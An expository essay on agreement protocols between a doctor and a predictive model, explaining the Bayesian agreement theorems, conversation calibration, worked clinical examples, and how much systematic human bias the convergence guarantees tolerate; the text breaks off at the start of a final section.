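# How far a human can depart from Bayesian rationality and still reach better decisions with a model

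## The exchange, and what a perfectly Bayesian participant would do

In an agreement protocol, two parties with different information about the same case take turns stating their predictions, revising as they go, until the predictions match. Economists began studying these protocols in the 1970s to understand why reasonable people disagree at all. Computer scientists have since taken them up because one party can now be a predictive model and the other the person who has to act on its output. If both parties are perfect Bayesians, meaning that they start from a set of probabilities and revise them exactly as probability theory prescribes, theorems guarantee that they will quickly agree on a prediction that is, on average, at least as good as the one either started with. People don't reason this way, so whether the exchange is reliable with a real person depends on how much of the Bayesian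 ideal the guarantees require.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) starts from a doctor and a diagnostic model. The model has learned from far more patients than any doctor will meet, but the doctor notices things that are hard to encode, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Even if the model is more accurate on average, the doctor should disregard it for some patients. Requiring the doctor to defer would waste what the examination found, but the doctor shouldn't ignore the model either, because that would discard everything it learned from other patients.

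### How the exchange runs

The theory treats cases as arriving one per day, so "day" here means one patient. Each day goes as follows.

1. The model receives its data on the patient, say the record and the laboratory values. The doctor receives the findings of the examination. Neither sees what the other has.
2. In round 1 the model states a prediction between 0 and 1, for instance the risk that an operation will go wrong.
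3. In round 2 the doctor, having read that number, states a prediction too.
4. They continue in alternation, the model in odd rounds and the doctor in even ones. Each may draw on everything seen so far, including earlier days.
5. When the two latest predictions differ by less than a tolerance ε, fixed in advance, the exchange ends. This is ε-agreement.
6. Both sides then learn the true outcome, and the next day begins.

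Roth, in *Task Specific Uncertainty Quantification*, gives a short example with ε = 0.02. The model puts the risk of an operation at 0.2, the doctor answers 0.4, the model moves to 0.34, and the doctor replies 0.32. The exchange ends there because some definitions, including the one used here, let it stop at a difference of exactly ε. The doctor started above the model and finished below it. Bayesians can cross like this, unlike two people splitting the difference, because each treats the other's number as a clue to evidence they have not seen.

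The human and the model exchange only numbers. *Collaborative Prediction via Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Goel, 2025) presents this as a strength of the design, since nobody has to translate a physician's impressions into a format that a neural network can process, or the reverse.

### Priors, calibration and squared error

Suppose one in ten operations of a certain kind leads to a complication. A doctor who knows only this has a prior, the probability held before seeing evidence about the case, of 0.10. The doctor then finds a sign that occurs in 60% of patients who go on to have the complication and 20% of those who do not. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 will have the complication and 60 of them will show the sign; 900 will not have it, and 180 of them will show the sign. So 60 of the 240 patients with the sign will have the complication, and the revised probability, called the posterior,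 is 0.25. A Bayesian updates in this way on every piece of evidence, including what another person says.

Calibration is a check on a long run of predictions, which Roth explains with rain forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if it rained on 70% of the days when they announced a 70% chance of rain, on 20% of the days when they announced a 20% chance, and so on for every other number they announced.

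Calibration alone is a modest virtue. Where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell wet days from dry ones. Squared error also reflects how well a forecaster separates the two. It is the squared gap between prediction and outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none), averaged over days. The forecaster who always says 50% has a squared error of 0.25. One who says 90% on half the days and 10% on the others, and is calibrated in both cases, has a squared error of 0.09.

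Dawid proved in 1982, as Collina and colleagues recall, that a Bayesian with a correct prior is calibrated. But a calibrated forecaster can be far from Bayesian. Someone who ignores all evidence and always predicts 50% is calibrated if the event happens half the time. It is therefore possible to assume less than Bayesian rationality. Conversation calibration, for example, requires only that a side's predictions be right on average given the other side's previous message.

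### Three theorems

Aumann (1976) proved the founding result in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge is a strong condition. Both people must know both posteriors, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows that, and so on without end.

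The proof starts from the smallest set of possible situations that is common knowledge between the two people. This set consists of whole blocks of situations that person 1 cannot tell apart. Person 1's posterior must be the same in every block, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability given the whole set is an average across the blocks, so it equals person 1's posterior. The set also consists of whole blocks for person 2, so by the same argument the probability equals person 2's posterior. Since the two share a prior, this probability is the same for both, and their posteriors must be equal.

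Merely knowing each other's numbers does not suffice. Aumann shows this with an example of four equally likely states, which translates easily to the clinic:

| Patient type | Does the operation go wrong? | What the model's data show | What the examination shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | yes | W or X | not Z |
| X | no | W or X | not Z |
| Y | no | Y or Z | not Z |
| Z | yes | Y or Z | Z |

Suppose the patient is of type W. The model's probability is 1/2, as it would be for any patient, so the doctor knows it without asking. The doctor's probability is 1/3, which can be computed from the model's data because they rule out type Z. Each side therefore has access to the other's probability, yet the two differ. They can differ because the doctor can't be sure that the model's data determine the doctor's probability. The doctor cannot rule out type Y, and for a patient of type Y the data would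 not determine it.

The exchange brings the doctor and the model to agreement in round 4. The model first outputs 1/2, which gives the doctor no new information. The doctor then states 1/3, which rules out type Z for everyone. If the patient were type Y, the model's next output would be 0, meaning that the operation is certain to go well. The model outputs 1/2 again, so the doctor learns that the patient is type W or X and moves to 1/2 as well.

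Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this exchange always ends in agreement if the number of possible situations is finite. Each statement rules out the situations in which the speaker would have said something else. This can happen only a finite number of times, and once no more situations can be ruled out, the posteriors are common knowledge and Aumann's theorem applies. The exchange can still be long. For any number n, they also constructed a case in which the two participants repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree only at step n.

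*Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that any finite sequence of alternating predictions can be a perfectly rational conversation under some prior and some division of the evidence, as long as neither side claims certainty while the other disagrees. In one of the paper's examples, both sides say 1/4 twice, apparently in agreement, and then both jump to 3/4. So a doctor who repeats the same number for six rounds may be stubborn or may be reasoning flawlessly, and we can't tell which from the record of that one exchange.

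Neither of these theorems gives a useful limit on the length of the conversation. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson 2004, usually cited as 2005) gives one by relaxing the goal. The two participants need only come within ε of each other, and may fail to do so with probability δ. Then at most 1/(ε²δ) messages suffice, which is 64 messages when ε and δ are both 1/4 and 1,000 when both are 0.1. These are upper bounds, and Roth's example needed only four statements, though Aaronson also constructed cases in which the ordinary exchange takes almost 1/ε² messages. Surprisingly, the bound does not depend on how much each side knows or how complex the prior is. With a larger constant, the result holds even if each message is only a two-bit summary amounting to "high", "medium" or "low".

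When a Bayesian revises a prediction after hearing the other side's, the new prediction has a lower squared error than the one just heard, by exactly the average squared distance between the two. So as long as the sides are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, each message reduces the error by more than ε²δ. Squared error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the sides can disagree this much for at most 1/(ε²δ) messages.

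### What the theorems require of a person

All three results assume that the two sides share a prior. Aaronson's probability of success is calculated under that prior, so it applies to real patients only if the prior is also correct. If it is not, Aaronson concedes, "it seems difficult to prove anything", because the true cases might all be ones that both parties thought extremely unlikely. For example, a doctor and a model that had both formed their expectations on adults could readily agree about a child and both be far off.

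It is unclear whether a doctor and a model could share a prior. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people's probabilities differ only because they have had different information. Aaronson defends a version of this claim, that two people whose priors differ had the same prior before whatever caused them to diverge. That is at least arguable for two humans, but it is hard to say what the earlier moment would be for a physician and a neural network. Goel lists the common prior among the framework's limitations because physicians and models differ so much in training and experience. Aumann observed that even some people who respect each other's opinions still "disagree heartily", perhaps because each suspects the other of the systematic biases that Tversky and Kahneman had documented two years earlier.

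The other requirement is exact revision on every message, which may be the more alien of the two. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5% and Alice puts it at 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect her answer to move Bob to 90% on average, though few people enter an argument expecting that much movement. He may end up at 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows, but her best forecast of his next opinion is her own current one.

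The listener also can't follow a fixed rule about how far to move. In Aumann's example, two people privately toss the same coin, with every bias of the coin equally likely beforehand. If each tosses once and one gets heads and the other tails, their posteriors for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3, and both move to 1/2 on hearing each other's number. But three heads and a tail also give 2/3. If the first person's 2/3 is based on those four tosses and the second's 1/3 on a single tail, the pooled answer is 4/7. If the 1/3 is based on four tosses and the 2/3 on one, it is 3/7. Someone who does not know how many tosses a number is based on needs a probability for each possibility, and must revise those probabilities as the conversation goes on. A doctor who hears "0.2" from a model has the same problem, with thousands of variables instead of a coin. A human attempting this inference is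 likely to get stuck. A LessWrong review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* describes learning that the other side's credence is now 70% and having no idea what that implies.

Computers face the same difficulty. If n yes-or-no facts describe a situation, the prior has to cover 2ⁿ situations, and Aaronson remarks that n = 10,000 is already too much to ask. The same paper therefore offers a version for reasoners with limited computing power. They add a little random noise to each stated number to hide small errors in their estimates. They approximate the ideal posterior by drawing samples of what the other side might have seen, of what that side might think the first had seen, and so on down a tree. Each must be able to sample from the other's probabilities as well as its own. The computing time depends on n only through the time needed to draw each sample, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). At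 ε = δ = 1/2, which asks the parties to come within half the scale of each other half of the time, the bound in *The Complexity of Agreement* exceeds 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ calls to the sampling and evaluation routines, a number with more than 11,000 digits. Aaronson expected later work to shrink the exponent and pointed out that real reasoners can probably sample more cleverly than the analysis allows, but nobody could run the procedure as it stands.

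There is also evidence that part of the difficulty lies in the task itself. *Bayesian Decision Making in Groups is Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2017) studies Bayesians who repeatedly announce their beliefs to their neighbours on a network. It proves that computing the correct announcement is NP-hard, which is strong evidence that no efficient method exists. Approximation doesn't help, because it is hard even to tell a posterior almost wholly on one answer from a posterior almost wholly on the other. *Reasoning in Bayesian Opinion Exchange Networks Is PSPACE-Hard* (Hązła, Jadbabaie and colleagues, 2018) extends the result to a still more demanding class of problems. These results are a reason not to assume that exact revision takes only effort. But they describe the worst case, and the 2017 proof depends on agents drawing inferences about others whom they observe only indirectly,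 so they don't show that a conversation between one doctor and one model is intractable.

### Agreement, lower error and better decisions

With perfect Bayesians, it is easy to confuse agreement with the other things a hospital might want from the exchange. Agreement alone is easy to reach. In an example of Aaronson's, two parties who ignore all their evidence and both say 1/3 agree before the first message. Aaronson says that the theorem concerns agreement between the parties, and that whether their expectations match external reality "is irrelevant" to the number of messages.

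Lower squared error is worth more, and the budget argument shows that Bayesians with a correct prior get it as a by-product. But the error is only lower than when the two began. Pooling all their information might have reduced it further, though Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare among Bayesians.

A more accurate estimate does not always change the decision. Suppose the doctor operates only if the risk is below 0.30. In Roth's example the doctor moves from 0.40 to 0.32, which may be a large gain in accuracy, but does not operate at either estimate. A move from 0.31 to 0.29 would barely change the squared error but would lead the doctor to operate. Collina and colleagues therefore measure utility separately when the two sides exchange recommended actions, adding up the utility of those actions once the outcomes are known. For a Bayesian with a correct prior, extra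 information cannot make decisions worse on average, so greater accuracy does not come at the expense of expected utility. But agreement is still a poor proxy for a good choice. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) analyses parties who tell each other which action they expect to be best. Reaching agreement can take them arbitrarily many bits even in problems that a short conversation could solve, and the utility of the action they agree on can fall exponentially as the problem requires more communication.

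## What can be asked of the human instead, and why it leads to agreement

The squared-error argument for Bayesians requires only that each new prediction be right on average over the cases in which the speaker had just heard the same number and gave the same reply. It works whether the speaker reached that reply by Bayes' rule, by long practice or by reading it off a chart. In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina and colleagues call this condition conversation calibration and prove that two parties who satisfy it agree about as quickly as Aaronson's perfect Bayesians.

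### Right on average, given the last message

Conversation calibration requires that, across all the days on which the model predicted 0.6 in round 1 and the doctor replied with 0.75 in round 2, 75% of the operations led to a complication. For every other pair of predictions, the complication rate must likewise match the doctor's number. This also applies to every later round in which the doctor speaks, where the doctor's prediction is paired with the model's most recent one. The model must meet the same condition in its own rounds, with the roles reversed.

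In symbols, let y be the outcome on a given day (1 for a complication, 0 for none), and let k be an even round, so that the doctor is speaking. The doctor is conversation calibrated if, for every such k and every pair of values v′ and v,

Σ (v − y) = 0,

where the sum runs over the days that reached round k, on which the model said v′ in round k − 1 and the doctor said v in round k.

Such a group of days is called a cell here. Dividing the sum by the number of days in the cell gives the conditional bias, which is the stated prediction minus the average outcome. The condition therefore requires zero conditional bias in every cell. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, write the same requirement as a conditional probability. The probability of the outcome, given that the last message was v′ and the reply is v, must equal v. Their version assumes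 that cases come at random from a fixed distribution. The version with sums applies to any sequence of days, even one that an adversary picks.

In the following log, which can be checked by hand, two doctors see the same ten patients after the model has given its first number. On days 5 and 10, the examination rules out a complication. Doctor A uses only the examination, while Doctor B also uses the model's number.

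| Day | Model, round 1 | Doctor A, round 2 | Doctor B, round 2 | Complication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | no |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | no |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | no |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | yes |
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | yes |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | yes |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.75 | no |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | no |

Doctor A is calibrated in the ordinary sense. Of the eight patients given a 0.5, four had a complication, and neither of the two given a 0 did. But sorting the days by the model's prediction shows that Doctor A's 0.5 was too high when the model gave 0.2, since only one patient in four had a complication, and too low when the model gave 0.6, since three in four did. The conditional bias is +0.25 in the first cell and −0.25 in the second, and the two cancel in the overall count. Doctor B's numbers are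 right in all four cells.

The average squared error is 0.20 for the model's first predictions, 0.20 for Doctor A's replies, and 0.15 for Doctor B's. Doctor A gained accuracy from the examination but lost exactly as much by ignoring the model.

If ε is 0.1, Doctor B and the model agree in round 2 on days 1 to 4, and the other six days go on to round 3. The model's next numbers have to be right on average within each group of those six days that share the same last number from Doctor B. Three of the four patients Doctor B gave 0.75 had a complication, and neither of the two given 0 did. The model can therefore meet the condition by repeating Doctor B's number, which ends the exchange.

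*Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* (Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth, 2026) justifies sorting by the last message only by ruling out two alternatives. The first requires a prediction to be right on average given everything both sides have said that day. A Bayesian with a correct prior would manage this, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If each message can take ten values, there are a million possible conversations of six rounds, and few of them would ever occur twice. The second alternative requires calibration in each round but ignores the other side's messages. This is easy to check, but Doctor A passes, so it doesn't show whether the two sides are using each other's messages. Sorting by the last message gives only 100 combinations of adjacent messages in each round, however long the conversation gets.

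### Buckets and distance to calibration

A model might output 0.2137 once and never again, so a cell defined by exact numbers could contain a single patient. The formal definition deals with this one way for the number just heard and another way for the reply.

It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into buckets of equal width, places the number just heard in one of them, and treats all messages in the same bucket as identical. The buckets can get narrower as cases accumulate. In the main result, their width is one over the cube root of the number of days, so it is 0.1 for a thousand days and 0.01 for a million.

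The definition measures how far the replies are from being calibrated. The obvious measure groups the days by the exact prediction and adds up the biases, but it is very sensitive to small changes in the predictions. For example, a forecaster who says 0.5 on 100 days is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 50 of them. If the forecaster had instead said 0.501 on the rainy days and 0.499 on the dry ones, it would always have rained after a 0.501 and never after a 0.499. The measure would jump from zero to almost 0.5 per day, although each forecast changed by only 0.001.

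Distance to calibration avoids this. Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, define it as the smallest total change to the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated in hindsight. In the rain example it is at most 0.1 over the 100 days, because moving each forecast by 0.001 makes the forecasts perfectly calibrated. Small changes in the predictions can change this measure only slightly. That suits people, who may say 30% for one patient and a third for the next without intending a difference.

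A doctor is approximately conversation calibrated if, in every round and for every bucket of the model's last message, the distance to calibration stays below some function of the number of days in that bucket. A typical function is the square root, which allows a total distance of 100 over 10,000 days, or 0.01 per day. In the log above, Doctor A's distance is 1 over the five days after a message of 0.2, and also 1 over the five days after a message of 0.6. Both equal 0.2 per day, and this rate would not shrink if the same pattern continued. Doctor B's distance is zero.

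### What the condition leaves open

Conversation calibration is a condition on the record of predictions and outcomes. It doesn't involve a prior, so a physician and a neural network don't need to share one. The mix of patients can also change from month to month, as long as the predictions stay right on average within each cell.

The doctor also doesn't have to keep track of the whole conversation to meet the condition. Suppose that in round 4 the doctor says 0.5 whenever the model's last number was 0.5. On half of those days, the model's number had risen from 0.3 in round 1, and 40% of the patients had a complication. On the other half, it had fallen from 0.7, and 60% had one. A Bayesian would say 0.4 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The doctor's 0.5 still satisfies conversation calibration, because it is right on average given the model's last message.

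The doctor can use any method of reasoning and doesn't have to know how the model works or what data it has. There is no rule about how far or in which direction to move in response to the model's number. The doctor also doesn't have to be consistent with their own earlier statements, because the condition never compares round 4 with round 2.

A hospital could also check this, though not from a single exchange. With the predictions and outcomes from several thousand exchanges, the hospital could sort the cases into cells and compute the averages.

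The doctor's results must still meet a high standard. A doctor whose risk estimates are right on average, but five points too high whenever the model gives a low risk, does not meet the exact condition. The condition also applies to every round that a substantial share of exchanges reach, and a doctor may be well calibrated in the first reply but much less so in the third.

### Bayesians satisfy it, and so do some very poor reasoners

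A Bayesian with a correct prior satisfies the condition whatever the other side does. Collina and colleagues prove this with a thought experiment. Suppose that, just before the Bayesian speaks in some round, someone secretly redraws the day's outcome from the Bayesian's own posterior. If the prior is correct, this doesn't change how often any combination of messages and outcomes occurs. The Bayesian's reply is then the true average of the redrawn outcome. That reply and the model's last message are both settled before the draw, so sorting the days by those two numbers can't introduce a bias. The prior has to cover how the model produces its messages as well as the patients, because otherwise the Bayesian could not interpret the messages correctly.

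Chance makes any finite record of predictions somewhat miscalibrated, even a Bayesian's. The paper bounds the total distance to calibration by an amount that grows roughly as the number of days to the power 3/4, so the distance per day shrinks to zero, but slowly.

The converse does not hold. Suppose Doctor C examines nobody and repeats whatever the model predicts. In the log, one of the five patients at 0.2 had a complication, as did three of the five at 0.6, so Doctor C's predictions match the complication rates in both cells. Doctor C is conversation calibrated and agrees with the model in round 2 every day, but adds no information, so the squared error stays at 0.20.

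A doctor who ignored the model and always gave the overall rate of 0.4 would fail the condition, being 0.2 too high after one message and 0.2 too low after the other. So the condition requires the doctor to take account of the model's number, but not of the patient. This is because, as Shi and colleagues point out, the definition conditions only on the probabilities that the two sides communicate, not on what the other side has privately observed. It doesn't condition on the speaker's own observations either.

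Agreement between conversation-calibrated parties therefore doesn't show that they have pooled what they know. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about the earlier theorem and replaces conversation calibration with a stronger condition. Within each cell, the speaker's predictions must do at least as well as every rule in a chosen class of rules that use the speaker's own evidence. If the class includes rules that always give the same number, this condition implies conversation calibration. Doctor C would fail it if the class also contained a rule that predicts 0 when the examination rules out a complication.

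### Why long disagreement has to be rare

The proof begins with a single cell. On n days the model said v′, the doctor replied v, and the average outcome was v, as the condition requires. On each of those days,

(v′ − y)² = (v′ − v)² + 2(v′ − v)(v − y) + (v − y)².

Now add this up over the n days. In the middle term, v′ − v is the same every day and the values of v − y sum to zero, so the term disappears. What remains is

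Σ (v′ − y)² − Σ (v − y)² = n(v′ − v)².

Over the days in a cell, the doctor's reply has a lower total squared error than the model's prediction. The reduction equals the squared gap between the two numbers times the number of days. On days 6 to 9 of the log, the model's 0.6 has a total squared error of 0.84 and Doctor B's 0.75 has a total of 0.75. The difference is 0.09, which is four times 0.15². The proof uses conversation calibration only in this step. If the reply is biased, part of the middle term remains and can cancel the reduction.

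Adding up all the cells in a round gives the total fall in squared error. Each day that continues to another round contributes at least ε², because the two numbers were at least ε apart. Days on which the exchange ends contribute zero or more. The average squared error over all days therefore falls by at least ε² times the share of days that continue. In the log, ε is 0.1 and six days out of ten continue, so the guaranteed fall is 0.006. The actual fall is 0.05, because most of the disagreements were wider than 0.1.

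The same reasoning applies to the model's reply to the doctor in round 3, and to every later round. If the speaker in a round is conversation calibrated and the two sides still disagree on more than a share δ of the days, that round reduces the average squared error by at least ε²δ. As with Bayesians, the error can't fall below zero, so this can continue for only about 1/(ε²δ) rounds.

The argument changes little when calibration is only approximate. The buckets make v′ slightly imprecise, and a small distance to calibration means v can differ slightly from the true average. A small shift in a prediction changes its squared error only slightly, so each round still makes progress if both imperfections are small compared with ε²δ.

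### The theorem

Theorem 3.1 of *Tractable Agreement Protocols* puts this together. Suppose that the human and the model are both conversation calibrated, up to stated errors, over T days. Then for any ε and δ between 0 and 1, they reach ε-agreement on a 1 − δ fraction of the days after at most K rounds, where

K ≤ 1/(ε²δ − β(T)).

Here β(T) combines the bucket widths and calibration errors of both sides, and it tends to zero as the number of days grows unless one side remains biased.

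The second half of the theorem concerns accuracy. Let E₁ be the average squared error of the model's first predictions and E₂ that of the human's first replies. For any round k that at least a δ fraction of the days reach, the average squared error of the human's predictions at round k is at most

min(E₁, E₂) − k(ε²δ − β(T)).

Where the exchange has ended before round k, the prediction on which it ended is the one that counts.

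Corollary 3.2 removes the error term once β(T) is at most ε²δ/2. Agreement then takes at most 2/(ε²δ) rounds on a 1 − δ fraction of the days, and accuracy is guaranteed to improve by at least ε²δ/2 per round.

The factor k is slightly too large. At k = 2, the inequality would make the error of the human's first replies smaller than itself, which is impossible. Adding up the gains round by round gives k − 3 gains after the human's first reply, for k of 3 or more, and k − 2 after the model's first prediction. The bound on the number of rounds should also be larger by one. These corrections don't matter for long conversations, but the formula shouldn't be used to claim a gain from a conversation of two or three rounds.

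The gain is also an average over all T days. The theorem implies that if many exchanges are still running at round 20, the predictions across all patients have improved a good deal since round 1. A long exchange about one patient isn't evidence that the final prediction for that patient is especially good.

Collina and colleagues prove a similar theorem for parties who exchange recommended actions, with the utility of the actions replacing squared error. They also give an algorithm that keeps the model conversation-calibrated whatever the human does, so the open question is whether the human can meet the condition.

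### How many rounds

For two choices of ε and δ, the corollary gives the following.

| | ε = 0.1, δ = 0.1 | ε = 0.2, δ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds allowed | 2,000 | 200 |
| Guaranteed fall in squared error per round | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| Days needed, before constants | 10⁹ | 10⁶ |
| Days needed, with the constant from the proof | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |

No doctor will exchange 200 numbers with a model about one patient, but these are worst-case bounds, and the worst case for the number of rounds is unusual. To reach that bound, the first predictions would have to be certain and wrong every time, which is what an average squared error of 1 means. In every round, the disagreements would also have to be barely wider than ε, on barely more than a fraction δ of the days.

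A more realistic limit on the number of rounds comes from the excess squared error, the part that the two sides could remove by using all their information. In the log this excess is 0.05, assuming that Doctor B's 0.15 is the best anyone could do with both the examination and the model's data. If both sides are exactly calibrated, each round in which they disagree on more than a share δ of the days reduces the excess by at least ε²δ. There can therefore be at most about 50 such rounds for ε = δ = 0.1, and about five for ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.25.

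One can also fix the number of rounds and bound the share of days that end in disagreement. If the doctor and the model stop after round 4, the squared error can have fallen three times, in rounds 2, 3 and 4. With an excess of 0.05 and ε = 0.2, they still disagree on at most 0.05/(3 × 0.04), or 42%, of days. With ε = 0.1 the same calculation gives more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A busy clinician might tolerate about four rounds at most, and at that length the theorem is useful only for fairly coarse agreement.

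Shi and colleagues analyse an artificial task where the squared error can be tracked exactly. In a three-round version, three facts are each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The first speaker knows the first and third facts, and the second knows the second. The true risk is 0.5, plus 0.20 times the first fact, plus 0.15 times the product of the first two, plus 0.10 times the product of all three. If the facts are +1, −1 and +1, the first speaker says 0.70, the second says 0.55, and the first then says 0.45, which is the true risk. Each speaker needs only the last number and their own facts, because they can infer from that number everything that matters about the earlier exchange.

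The excess squared error is 0.0725 before anyone speaks, when the best guess is 0.5. It falls to 0.0325 after the first message, to 0.01 after the second and to zero after the third. Each fall is the square of the distance the prediction moved, as in the calculation for a single cell. Shi and colleagues also trained neural networks on a five-round version, and the squared error of the networks' learned messages followed the predicted curve. So the steady fall does not depend on anyone calculating the posterior exactly. But the task was built so that every round reveals one new fact, and real patient cases are not structured that way.

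### How many days

The number of days is harder to dismiss. It is of order 1/(ε⁶δ³) if each side's distance to calibration grows like the square root of the number of days, which known algorithms can guarantee against any sequence of outcomes. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, sees 5,000 a year. Counting each patient as one day, a million cases would take 200 years and a billion would take 200,000. The constants in the proof multiply both figures by about 14,000.

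The totals are so large because the doctor must learn separately for each bucket. With a million days and buckets 0.01 wide, every round has 100 buckets. The worst-case analysis doesn't count what a doctor learns about patients the model put at 0.12 toward those it put at 0.47. People do generalise across buckets, which may help them or may spread the same bias over several buckets.

Better learning could reduce the number of days required, but only to a limit. If the distance to calibration grows like the number of days to the power α, the analysis requires on the order of 1/(ε²δ) days, raised to the power (2 − α)/(1 − α). For the square root, this exponent is 3. Qiao and Zheng prove that no forecaster can guarantee a distance that grows more slowly than the cube root of the number of days. That holds even if the outcomes are independent random bits, provided the adversary can at some point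 stop the randomness and repeat the same outcome from then on. With the cube root, the exponent would be 2.5, and the two earlier figures, ignoring constants, would fall to about 32 million and 100,000. If the adversary can't stop early, Qiao and Zheng show that the distance need only grow like a power of the logarithm of the number of days. The exponent then comes close to 2, which gives about a million and 10,000 cases. So a good part of the number required is there to protect against outcomes whose pattern changes without warning.

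These figures apply to someone who starts with no idea how their own numbers relate to outcomes and has to learn this from the outcomes alone. The theorem holds however the calibration was acquired. A doctor who is already close to conversation calibrated, through training or earlier practice, doesn't have to learn this relationship and needs the days only for chance to average out. Whether such doctors exist is an empirical question. The theory implies only that experience with a model during one career would not, by itself, be enough to guarantee this calibration.

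Learning on the job has two further problems. The guarantee covers only a fraction of the T days, which need not include the early ones. With δ = 0.25 and a million days, the exchange may fail to end quickly on 250,000 of them, and these could be the first 250,000, which is 50 years of patients. The protocol also requires both sides to see the true outcome every day. But a doctor who decides against an operation never finds out how it would have gone, so a doctor who habitually overestimates the risk may not see the outcomes that could correct the habit.

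### Back to a single conversation

Perfect Bayesians need none of this waiting. Collina and colleagues show that two Bayesians with the same correct prior reach ε-agreement about a single case within 3/(ε²δ) rounds, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.1, that is 3,000 rounds. Aaronson had proved the same bound directly, apart from the factor of 3.

The proof uses a hypothetical in which the two Bayesians go on to discuss an endless series of further cases, all drawn independently from the prior. Over enough cases both become as well calibrated as one likes, so the theorem applies and most of the conversations are short. But a Bayesian with the correct prior learns nothing from earlier cases, so every conversation has the same chance of being long, including the first. The first conversation is therefore probably short, even if the others never take place. The factor of 3 arises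 because the proof divides the permitted failure probability into three equal parts, two for the chance that one side or the other is badly calibrated and one for the chance that the conversation is long.

This last step doesn't work if the human is only conversation calibrated. The doctor may be learning over time, and the patients may be changing, so today's exchange may not resemble the average one. Even if a hospital knows that 90% of its exchanges end within a certain number of rounds, it can't assign a 90% probability to the current exchange doing so unless it has separate grounds for thinking that this patient and this doctor are typical of the record.

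The theorem extends to n parties if one of them, which can be the model, is conversation calibrated with respect to each of the others, and each of the others is conversation calibrated with respect to that one. The bound on the total number of rounds then grows in proportion to n, because each party must wait for all the others before speaking again.

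## How much systematic error in the human the guarantee tolerates

No real doctor will meet the exact condition, so anyone relying on the theorem needs to know how far off the replies can be before it stops applying. The bound that Collina and colleagues prove for the number of rounds, K, contains a term for this, β(T):

K ≤ 1/(ε²δ − β(T)).

Here ε²δ is the usual fall in squared error per round, and β(T) is how much of that fall imperfections on either side could cancel. If β(T) is as large as ε²δ, a round might produce no fall, and the theorem puts no limit on the number of rounds. The last lines of the published proof have a plus sign before β(T), but the minus sign in the theorem is correct. A plus sign would mean that badly calibrated people agree sooner.

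### What goes into β(T)

Written out in full,

β(T) = 3 × [ g_m + g_h + f_m(g_m T)/(g_m T) + f_h(g_h T)/(g_h T) ],

where m stands for the model and h for the human. Each g is a bucket width, and each f is the distance to calibration allowed over a given number of days. T days spread over 1/g buckets leave gT days in an average bucket, so f(gT)/(gT) is the miscalibration per day in a bucket of average size.

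Suppose a million days have passed, the buckets are 0.01 wide, and the distance to calibration grows like the square root of the number of days. An average bucket then holds 10,000 days and allows a distance of 100, or 0.01 per day. All four terms are 0.01, and β(T) is 0.12. With ε = δ = 0.1, ε²δ is 0.001, so β(T) is 120 times too large. At these rates, the denominator first becomes positive after about 1.7 trillion days.

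The factor of 3 converts miscalibration into squared error. Shifting a set of calibrated predictions by a total of γ raises their total squared error by at most 3γ. A factor of 2 would be enough, because between 0 and 1 the squared error changes at most twice as fast as the prediction.

### A bias that does not fade

All four terms shrink as the days accumulate, as long as both sides keep learning, but the error from a fixed habit does not. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated, the number of days is unlimited, and the doctor's average miscalibration stays at b. Then β(T) settles at 3b, and the theorem gives no bound once b reaches ε²δ/3. For ε = δ = 0.1, the bound behaves as follows.

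| Doctor's lasting miscalibration b | Rounds allowed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1,429 |
| 0.0002 | 2,500 |
| 0.0003 | 10,000 |
| 0.00033 or more | no bound |

The limit of 0.00033 is a thirtieth of a percentage point. A doctor who says 20% whenever the true complication rate is 20.04% exceeds it. A hospital could hardly detect this bias, because it would need about a million such patients just to bring the standard error of the complication rate down to the size of the bias. The coarser goal of ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.25 raises the limit to 0.0033, a third of a percentage point.

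The guarantee would tolerate slightly more bias if the proof used the factor of 2 and counted the doctor's bias only in the rounds where the doctor speaks. With both changes, the limit for ε = δ = 0.1 rises from 0.00033 to 0.001, which still requires far more precision than humans have.

Even a small tolerance is more than some related work offers. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) also assumes a calibrated human, but it states its theoretical results only for that case and proposes no remedy for when the assumption fails. For those cases, it simulates artificial experts whose answers are noisy or systematically biased.

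### Half the disagreement

A direct calculation gives a far looser limit. Collina and colleagues don't state it, but it follows from a small extension of the algebra for a single cell.

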